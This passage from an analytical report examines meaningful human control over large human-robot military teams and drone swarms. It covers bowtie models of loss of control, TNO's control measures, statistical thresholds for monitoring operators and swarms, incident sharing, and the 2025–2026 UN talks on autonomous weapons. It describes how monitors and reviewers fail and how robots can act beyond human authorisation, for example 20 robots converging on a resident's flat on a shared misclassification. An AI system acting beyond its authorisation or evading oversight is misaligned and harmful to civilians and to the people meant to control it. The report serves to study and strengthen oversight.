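2. **The system of systems.** Separately run systems work together, and emergent behaviour may appear that none of them would produce alone.
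3. **The organisation.** Its members train, assign authority and form a shared view of what is going on.
4. **Society.** Laws and moral norms apply, and different groups' interests have to be balanced.
5. **The Earth.** Many societies affect one another through politics, trade and the environment.
6. **Space.** Flemisch and colleagues include it because the Earth is part of a larger system and people already travel beyond it.

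Every level has physical, cognitive, ethical and legal aspects. In the gas bottle example, the knot is the moment when 20 robots stop searching for victims and close in on a resident's flat. The causes on the left include poor image recognition (level 1), a rule that lets robots act on each other's classifications (level 2) and an army that never assigned anyone to watch for this (level 3). The right side has an order to turn back, medical help for the victims who had to wait, and an investigation.

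The exercise helps investigators look beyond the nearest soldier for who was responsible. Flemisch and colleagues argue that people should be accountable only if they had enough ability, authority and freedom to control the situation. They also distinguish effective from meaningful control, using the example of a drug dealer who has perfect command of his attack dog. Control is meaningful only in relation to particular people's values, so a system may be under meaningful control for its users and still behave in ways that others find unacceptable. For example, a resident of the flat might well disagree with the soldiers about whether the search was acceptable.

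Prior control is on the left of the bowtie. Flemisch and colleagues write that the result of an instruction becomes less predictable as more time passes before it takes effect and as the systems become more complex. At some point, they write, most of the people involved would no longer call it control. They give no way to calculate that point, describe the diagram as a rough mind map, and acknowledge that nobody can yet quantify the tipping points of systems made up of people and technology. An officer could use the model to look for neglected causes, but not to determine whether 100 robots are too many.

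The bowtie method they borrowed also has limits when applied to swarms. SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks*, from an aviation project, explains that bowties work best when systems are predictable, hazards are well understood and human operators remain central to control. A swarm may lack all three. Analysts also have to think of an event before they can draw its bowtie, and emergent behaviour is often unforeseen.

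### Methods for one system and methods for many

HFM-330's report contains 17 possible methods for securing human control. Nordic Defence Sector reports that they range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training, and that the group found no universal solution. Boardman and McNeish describe the same kinds of measures in more detail. Some work for any number of linked systems, while others assume a single system with one user or a small crew.

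| Method | How it works | How well it extends to a network |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements | Each system must give trained people enough time, information and influence | Written for one system at a time |
| Interface design | The display shows the machine's state and the reasons for its advice | Mostly one user and one system |
| Measures of situation awareness | Testers check whether a person knows what is happening | One person, unless testers compare answers across the team |
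| Training | People learn what a system can and cannot do | Depends on whether they train with the whole network |
| Limits on place, time and behaviour | Planners restrict what robots may do | Any number of robots, but somebody must look for conflicting limits |
| Reassessment after integration | Engineers test systems again once they are joined | Designed for linked systems |
| Monitoring for emergent behaviour | Staff or software watch the group for unexpected patterns | Designed for linked systems |

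Reassessment is the most direct answer to growth in connections, but it soon requires a lot of testing. Ten types of system can form 45 pairs. An update to one type means testing nine pairs again, and if all ten types are updated each month, all 45 pairs need testing every month. There are also 968 combinations of three or more types. Engineers can test the most likely combinations and forbid some others, but an army at war will probably join systems that nobody has tested together, and it then has to rely on monitoring.

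Other researchers also see a need to look beyond a single supervisor. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for the HFM-377 symposium, Chiou and Lee write that more capable and interactive AI has challenged the familiar picture of a machine with a well-defined task and a human in the loop. AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency* gives advice for nine stages, from before development to the reuse or retirement of a system. An army that follows such advice will check for a loss of control at more stages, but it will still need to know which signs of it to look for during a mission.

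### TNO's three measures

Van Diggelen and colleagues proposed three ways to measure control. According to a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their research is a first step towards standards for analysing, designing and evaluating systems.

The first measure is **experienced control**, or how much control people feel they have. It is easy to collect, because testers only have to ask, and it can reveal problems. Soldiers in TNO's virtual-reality study, for example, felt less in control of a robot they could not see. But an operator whose screen shows 100 green icons may feel fully in control while 20 of them are out of date. Boardman and McNeish report a concern, raised at the United Nations talks, about "nominal human control", in which a person is present but has little or no power to affect the outcome. A questionnaire alone would not detect this if the person believed they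 had control. Testers could also check operators' beliefs against the facts, for instance by asking an operator where five particular robots are and how sure she is.

**Moral ability** is whether people have the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well. It is closer to control itself, and testers can measure much of it. But people may not use the ability they have, and the measure covers only decisions that reach a person. For example, an operator could have plenty of time and an excellent picture of everything else, but never decide whether the robots may enter a flat because the robots don't request permission.

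The third measure, **agreement with the team's values**, comes from asking people afterwards whether they find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. This can reveal bad decisions even when everybody had enough time to make them. However, if robots search the right flat by mistake, the soldiers may endorse the result even though nobody decided on it. The reviewers also know the outcome, which the operator did not know at the time, and they may share her blind spots. Armies seldom ask the residents, who might judge the decisions differently.

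Decisions are also harder to review when there are many robots. If 100 robots raise 120 moral questions an hour, a team makes 960 decisions in eight hours. If 2% of them, about 19, were unacceptable, a panel that reviewed 50 decisions chosen at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the 19. It would have to review about 140 to be 95% sure of finding at least one. A team with five robots would make only 48 decisions in the same time, and a panel could review them all. The panel would also need the robots' recordings to look for decisions missing from the list, such as when the robots passed by a victim.

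### Signals from the people

All three of these measures are better suited to exercises than to a mission. During a mission, software could monitor heart rate, breathing, speech or brain activity for signs of overload. Adams and colleagues did this with DARPA's swarm commanders, whose workload estimates were over the limit 3.1% of the time. Their software estimated workload every five seconds. At the same rate of overload, monitoring 30 soldiers and sounding an alarm for every estimate over the limit would produce about 670 alarms an hour. An alarm that sounded only after a full minute of continuous overload would go off far less often and would still have caught the two longest episodes at DARPA's last exercise, each of which lasted around four minutes.

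Body sensors suit a seated operator much better than a soldier climbing stairs, whose heart rate rises from exertion. Their software would also have to work for people whose data it wasn't trained on, which Distefano and colleagues' software did badly. Soldiers may object to a device that shows their superiors how frightened they were, and they have a reason to take the sensors off if the army uses the data to decide promotions.

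Even a perfect reading would measure strain rather than control. An operator who approves everything without looking may be relaxed. The system's log can show more about her control because it can record how long each question was on her screen, what she opened before answering, and whether she overrode the machine.

Approvals are hard to interpret. Suppose that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and that a careful reviewer rejects 92% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. She then rejects 4.6% of all recommendations. The chance that she would approve any given 64 in a row is a little under 5%, so a run of that length is a reasonable sign that a reviewer has stopped checking. At 40 recommendations an hour, a run of 64 takes about an hour and a half.

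If engineers improve the system until only 0.5% of its recommendations are wrong, collecting the same evidence takes about 650 approvals, or 16 hours. An inattentive reviewer can therefore go unnoticed for longer as the system improves. Frequent overrides are also hard to interpret, because they may mean that the reviewer is careful, that the machine performs badly, or that the reviewer distrusts machines in general.

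Planting errors would be a faster way to test whether the reviewer notices wrong recommendations. During a rehearsal, an instructor could insert 20 of them and count how many she catches. In a real mission, this would be dangerous unless the software reliably blocked any that she approved, and it would take up some of her time when she has least to spare.

Time per decision can also be misleading. The log starts timing when a question appears on the screen, even if the person is still dealing with the previous one. Reviewers who learn that the army checks for answers under ten seconds may also delay their answers past that limit. Short times are therefore stronger evidence of hasty review than long times are of careful review.

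### Thresholds for 30 soldiers and 100 robots

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided beforehand when it should go off and what should happen next. The following thresholds for the enlarged team use invented figures, most of them from the earlier examples. An army would have to replace them with figures from its own exercises.

| Kind of growth | Signal | Threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
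| More robots per person | Moral questions per hour, together with the typical time per answer | 126 an hour for three people, or answers twice as fast as in rehearsal | Bring in a fourth person, or have robots wait |
| More people sharing robots | Handovers that the next person has not accepted; contradictory orders to one robot | 30 seconds without acceptance; any contradiction | The previous person stays responsible; a named officer settles the conflict |
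| More connections between robots | Robots that change task within the same minute without a human order | 15 robots | Robots stop acting on each other's classifications until someone has checked the source |

**More robots per person.** The first threshold is based on the finding that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. Three people who need a minute per question can answer 180 an hour, so their threshold is 70% of that, or 126. The team's normal load is 120. Because questions arrive at random, they would exceed the threshold by chance in more than a quarter of all hours, and people would soon ignore the alarm. A fourth person would raise the threshold to 168, which the normal load would hardly ever reach by chance. The calculation therefore shows before the mission starts that three people are too few, although their average wait of 27 seconds looked acceptable.

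Monitoring has to cover both the number of questions and the time per answer. If the three people start taking 30 seconds per answer, they are busy only a third of the time, and their workload no longer looks like a problem. But a large drop in the typical answer time is a reason to check what they are approving.

When soldiers share robots, a handover can leave a robot with no one responsible for it. Suppose each of 100 robots passes from one soldier to another four times an hour, and each handover leaves a ten-second gap. The gaps total 4,000 seconds an hour, so on average slightly more than one robot has no responsible person at any moment. A rule that the previous soldier stays responsible until the next one accepts would close this gap. Software can enforce the rule but can't check whether the soldiers understand it. An officer could check by picking a robot at random and asking two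 soldiers who is in charge of it. If the soldiers are confused about 10 of the 100 robots, asking about ten different robots has a 67% chance of finding at least one case of confusion, and asking about 30 has a 98% chance.

If each robot changes its task by itself once every 20 minutes on average, the whole team makes about five such changes a minute. If the changes are independent, 15 or more will occur in a given minute only about once in 74 hours. Twenty robots all heading for the flat with the gas bottle would therefore set off the alarm before most of them arrived.

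However, robots in a healthy swarm coordinate, so their changes are not independent. For example, ten robots may rightly take over the work of a group that has run out of battery. The threshold has to be set from recordings of normal missions, and it will be too high to detect small faults, such as six robots acting on a shared mistake or one robot hovering over a school.

To help with this, the display could show a second signal, the number of separate sensors a classification comes from. If 20 robots report a bomber and all 20 reports come from one camera, the operator should see one source. In Iraq, the Patriot units treated one another's reports as confirmation of a missile that did not exist. The army could require a human check before robots enter a home based on a single source, however many robots report the same thing.

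None of these alarms works for robots that have lost contact. If 30 of the 100 robots lose contact behind concrete walls, the number of questions and task changes falls, so every reading improves. The display therefore needs a separate count of silent robots with its own alarm threshold, and each robot needs a limit on what it may start by itself while cut off.

### Reporting incidents

Boardman and McNeish's conditions for human control include ways to report mistakes and losses of control, and an organisational culture that supports people who report them. The soldiers who stopped 20 robots in time could use such reports to share what they learned with other units that need to know it.

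NATO already has a body for spreading experience, the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon. Its magazine, *The Explorer* (2025), covers a joint initiative that supports the lessons-learned work of both NATO and the Ukrainian armed forces. But these lessons are usually findings that staff have analysed and written up, and a sergeant who called back 20 robots after two minutes, with nobody hurt, may not think of it as a lesson. Armed forces hold inquiries after serious accidents, but as the Patriot shootdowns showed, little of the result may become public, and it can take a long time.

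Civil aviation had a similar problem. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew that had not received the warning made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The American Aviation Safety Reporting System started in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and passes on warnings. The regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. People have sent in well over a million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a problem doesn't measure how common it is, but one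 good report can expose a confusing chart or procedure.

Armed forces could copy the separation between those who collect reports and those who punish. But they could not rely on people alone to report incidents. A pilot usually notices a near miss, while a soldier with 100 robots may never learn that one of them flew low over a funeral. Reports would also have to come from the robots' logs, which somebody would have to read.

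Allies that shared fault reports would notice rare faults much sooner. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 hours of robot operation. An army whose robots run for 2,000 hours a month will see it about once in five months and may dismiss it as chance. Ten such armies that pool their reports will see it about twice a month and can look for what the cases have in common.

Allies nevertheless have strong reasons to withhold information. If a report reveals that robots mistake gas bottles for bombs, an enemy can put out gas bottles to deceive them. A report may also expose a secret sensor, breach a contract with the manufacturer or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. A government that has just promised its parliament that people are always in control will be reluctant to document exceptions. An ally may also keep its data in a format that others cannot read, which helped to delay the British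 inquiry into the Tornado.

Allies could overcome some of the obstacles to sharing incident reports by leaving out sensitive details. A report could explain that one robot's error spread to 20 others before a person noticed, without giving the place, the unit or the robot's model. Commanders elsewhere could then check whether their own robots act on each other's classifications. But engineers would need the model and the software version to fix the fault, and those are the details an ally is most likely to keep secret. NATO could let a small group of cleared engineers see the full reports and send everyone else the shortened ones.

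Civilian companies with secrets to protect still publish some of their failures. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, describes misbehaviour by its models in system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

The number of published cases is hard to interpret, though, because it depends on how much a company tests its models, how closely it watches them and which cases it chooses to publish. A competitor that has published none may have worse models or may not be looking for cases. Similarly, the first army in an alliance to report its robots' failures honestly would seem to have the worst robots, unless all the members agreed to publish their robots' operating hours and how they had searched for incidents.

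## The international debate among governments, companies and researchers

Armies are unlikely to share reports of their robots' failures unless their governments agree to it, and the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have not done so. Their draft of December 2025 would require states to have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the laws of war, but would not require them to tell anyone else about those incidents.

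These governments meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention is a framework whose five protocols each cover one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

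Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group for the next three years and worked from a single draft, the "rolling text", which he revised after each round of talks.

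The December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a few pages long and does not contain the words "swarm" or "network". It addresses size in a clause on limiting the scale of an operation, and connections between machines only indirectly, in the definition of a weapon system.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgement"

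By 2024, the draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) put that phrase in brackets after "meaningful human control", as if the two meant the same thing. In a 2025 paper submitted to the United Nations, states in favour of a treaty noted "growing convergence" around a third wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The December 2025 draft adopted this wording.

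The new phrase sets a lower standard than the TNO definition, because it requires only the judgement and control needed to comply with international law in the circumstances. Letting the standard vary with circumstances makes sense for a naval gun that fires by itself only in open water. But an army could also argue that less supervision is appropriate for a swarm too large to supervise.

At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. Israel welcomed the change because the existing order could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army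 needs. Norway was very sceptical because it considered the existing wording already a major concession, and Pakistan feared that the new order would suggest that a machine could control itself.

The dispute over word order reflected a disagreement about prior and real-time control. Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon if changed circumstances meant the law required one.

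Israel went furthest in the other direction, objecting to any wording that might require a human determination for each use. It argued that people can also exercise judgement beforehand through design, mission planning and limits on the system. Pakistan warned that commanders could then satisfy the text by making a careful assessment in advance, regardless of whether they could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's concern matters most for large swarms, because their planners are the most likely to have missed something.

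The final report uses the phrase "control and human judgement". Before its adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. Campaigners noticed the move away from the word "meaningful", and the list of side events kept by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), includes one on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the word, including in the full title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

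### Limits on targets, area, duration and scale

The December draft recommended restricting "the scale of the operation", including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. It also recommended confining weapons to a defined perimeter, and said that either people must be able to deactivate them in time or the weapons should disable themselves.

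In his proposals for the September session, the chair removed the reference to the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that "scale" already covered the number but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. It had in mind a limit on engagements, after which somebody must authorise the weapon again.

A limit on how many attacks one authorisation can cover would tie the number of human decisions to the number of attacks, as Article 36 originally wanted, but at a rate the army could choose. Suppose 50 drones can each attack once and an authorisation covers ten attacks. Someone then has to make five decisions. With 500 drones, it would be 50 decisions, unless the army raised the limit to 100 attacks. It would then be five again, with each decision covering ten times as many attacks.

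No version of the clause specifies how high a limit may be. The ICRC's delegate pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration either, and argued that they were already so general that diluting them further would make them meaningless. Israel and Canada regarded them as tools to choose from according to the circumstances. In the revised draft of 3 September, the chair brought one of the measures, apparently this clause, back into line with the group's 2023 report and added some clarification, according to another United Nations transcript. The 2023 report had listed target types, duration, area and scale.

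The ICRC also wanted to limit what autonomous weapons may attack. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the text:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people
- a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

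The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, because they might kill civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It supports the second rule because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. An earlier draft contained a similar rule.

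Both rules work the same way for one drone as for a thousand, because neither requires counting anything. They would also keep autonomous weapons out of many of the hardest situations, such as a block of flats where a resident with a gas bottle looks like a bomber. They would not have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, because the Patriot units mistook both aircraft for missiles, which are military objectives by nature. A low limit on the number of engagements helps with such mistakes, because it stops a faulty system after a few attacks, whatever it has mistaken for a target. The ICRC was therefore right to ask for a limit on engagements as well as the two rules.

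The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

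Those last four qualities are the hardest to achieve in a large network. The chair had earlier replaced a requirement to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects with a requirement that those capabilities and effects *can* be understood, because understanding "is difficult to ensure". An army could meet the weaker requirement by providing a manual, even if nobody on duty had read it.

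### Whether rules for one weapon fit a network

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening. The definition is broad enough to cover a camera drone, a targeting program and a missile launcher working together. It is less clear when separate machines that exchange data become "functionally integrated".

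The definition also stops applying as soon as a person intervenes, so it excludes a network in which officers spend 20 seconds on each name that software proposes, as Abraham's sources described in Gaza. The December 2025 draft also omits a clause from the 2024 draft that covered weapons needing only nominal human input after activation. Article 36 had welcomed that clause as a way to close loopholes.

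Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded his understanding that the final definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. By his account, a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it chooses what to attack within a category of targets, but apparently not if it is sent against a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation.

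The swarm in the earlier example was launched at a tank formation that scattered before the swarm arrived. Under the chair's distinction, it falls outside the definition as long as it attacks the tanks the brigade picked out, but inside if it looks for any tank in the area. The two sets of tanks may be indistinguishable from the air, so the swarm's legal status would depend on what the brigade intended and whether the software can tell one tank from another. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, asks in its full title whether the definition amounts to "Consensus Without Agreement".

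Even when a network clearly counts as an autonomous weapon, the draft's measures become harder to apply:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | One armed drone | 100 armed drones that share data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of engagements | Count the drone's attacks | The total depends on whether the limit applies to each drone or to the group |
| Limit the area and duration | Set a boundary and a time | A replacement drone may start the clock again |
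| Make timely deactivation possible | Send a stop command | Some drones may be out of contact |
| Let only people make significant changes to mission parameters | Lock the target list | One drone's mistaken report can redirect the others without changing the list |
| Review modifications that affect targeting | Test the new version | A new data link can change the group's behaviour while every drone stays the same |

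The first row can greatly change how many attacks the network may carry out before anyone has to authorise more. If each of 100 drones may attack twice, the limit is 200 attacks, but if the group counts as one system, the limit is two. The draft could support either reading, and an army that needs to act quickly would have a reason to prefer the one that allows 200.

Drafters could fix much of this without a separate treaty on swarms. They could apply each limit to everything covered by one authorisation, however many machines take part, and require a new review whenever engineers connect systems in a way that affects targeting. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies recommends something close to the second idea, continuous legal review of systems that have changed materially.

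Some lawyers already treat the connections among humans and machines as a separate problem. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the research service of the German Bundestag, sets out criteria for effective human control, including understanding of the system, predictability and a real chance to intervene. It discusses lost data links and swarms separately, in a chapter on special cases.

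### The Seventh Review Conference

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a treaty, including 70 of the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, which would end with a draft protocol.

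Supporters argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Panama said that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. Austria wanted common rules to keep each country from interpreting the law in its own way, and warned that "another deliberative mandate" would not settle what the experts had left open. Austria's statement is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

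Russia said at the same meeting that international law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It also expects such weapons to reduce the harm that war does. Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. According to Pakistan's delegate, the United States proposed in the expert group that people put their judgements into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before a weapon is used. This fits the Pentagon's directive, which allows prior control.

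The two sides agree on principle more than their votes suggest. Both want human control, and both accept that it need not be constant. They disagree about who decides how much control is enough. This is the main issue for large networks, because a state that sets its own standard can lower it as its swarms grow.

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the morning of 21 November. A clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who is critical of the outcome, describes how the plan was weakened during the last night. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly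 objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions", and by half past three all three were gone from the text.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but not to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is binding, the legal news service JURIST reports. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but a majority cannot adopt one under the consensus rule.

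Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it in another forum, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia says that discussing the matter there would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the armies most likely to use large swarms, although it might influence what their allies and suppliers are willing to do.

### American policy and the summits

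For now, national policies matter more than international rules. The American directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, requires these weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If they cannot, they must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

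These limits resemble the ones in the UN draft, and they apply to a major military power today. Under the directive's first version, from 2012, testers also had to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex environments. But the directive sets no maximum number of robots per person, and the Pentagon can change this policy by itself. The reviews cover weapon systems, so software that links systems already in service might not need a review unless officials treat it as a weapon system in its own right, as CSIS proposed.

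Governments also discuss military AI at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which began in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action". At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The declaration's principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

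The summits cover more than autonomous weapons, which is useful for discussing networks in which software proposes targets and people approve them. The UN is also moving toward this broader scope. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) discusses a new UN forum on military uses of AI. The broader scope makes it easier to talk about data links and decision-support software, but it may make a binding agreement even harder to reach.

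### Company promises and standards

Horan and colleagues find that the expert group's 2026 report places few direct obligations on the companies that write the software for large human-robot teams, and call for stronger technical standards.

Armed forces have standards for connecting machines. One NATO standard, STANAG 4586, defines the messages that pass between a drone and its control station, so that one ally can receive pictures from another's drone or fly it. A country that adopts the standard can bind manufacturers to it by writing it into contracts. The standard covers whether a station can control a drone, but does not ensure that the person at the station has time to think. There seems to be no equally binding standard for human control over shared software. The requirements that NATO's researchers drafted could become one if buyers filled in the bracketed blanks with figures.

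Companies have also made promises. In 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. It is unclear whether the pledge covers an unarmed robot that finds a target and sends its position to somebody else's drone. Companies can also withdraw such promises, as Google did in February 2025 when it removed from its AI principles a commitment not to develop AI for weapons.

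The developers of large AI models joined this debate in early 2026, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in use on classified networks, accepted military work but refused to let its model be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough for them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

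The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

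OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the same day as Trump's order. The contract language OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive does not require manual control, so this clause may rule out very little. OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. That makes it harder to put a model in charge of a drone that has lost contact, but a model in a data centre can still assign tasks to a hundred connected drones.

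Both companies' limits concern autonomous weapons, but it is hard to say where these begin in a network. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had entered the Pentagon's $100 million challenge for software to command groups of drones. The Pentagon did not select its proposal, in which Claude would have turned a commander's intentions into instructions for the drones while people supervised. The proposal does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's limit, because a person would have remained in charge of the drones. But a language model that divides a mission among many drones can also influence which victims they find first or which targets they reach. Whether the person is in control then depends on how much time and information they have and how many drones they supervise, which a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" does not specify.

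A developer may also be unable to check how an army uses its model on a classified network. The developer can refuse a contract, train the model to decline some requests or ask for its own engineers to be present, but none of these steps shows the developer how long an operator looked at a plan before approving it.

### Researchers and the records they lack

Researchers take part in the UN talks mainly as observers and advisers. In 2026, UNIDIR presented a field manual on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and ran workshops in which delegates worked through realistic fictional scenarios. SIPRI and Canada's defence department held a briefing on buying military AI responsibly. Armies specify how people and machines will work together when they buy these systems. Stop Killer Robots organised several events, including a conversation with investors.

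Observers' access depends on the same consensus rule as everything else. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the convention's annual meeting only if they restricted observers, so the members met informally instead. In January 2026, the chair of the expert group held a separate online consultation for observers and presented the latest changes to the draft, as described in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). But at the Review Conference, the delegates worked on the decisive wording in closed meetings.

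Even with better access to the meetings, researchers would lack the most important data. To find out whether people control large teams, they would need to know how many robots each operator supervised, how long operators took to make each decision, how often they rejected the software's proposals, and what the robots did while out of contact. If these records exist, armies and their suppliers have them. The Pentagon is withholding the results of its drone-command challenge until the challenge ends, and Israel has not published its review times.

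Researchers have had more success getting access to soldiers. Military personnel took part in both the *Black Box Warfare* and TNO studies, but only in simulations. Scientists in government laboratories may see more of the real records, but they are seldom free to publish them.

Horan and colleagues call for a structured way for industry and independent experts to inform future international rules. The experts' advice would be more useful if they could also examine data. An army could give a few cleared researchers its approval logs, with the targets' names and locations removed, and let them publish only summary figures, such as the share of proposals that officers refused and the median time they took to decide. An enemy would learn little from these figures. A government that says its officers examine every target could cite the figures as support, and its critics could check whether officers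 became quicker to approve as the number of proposals grew.
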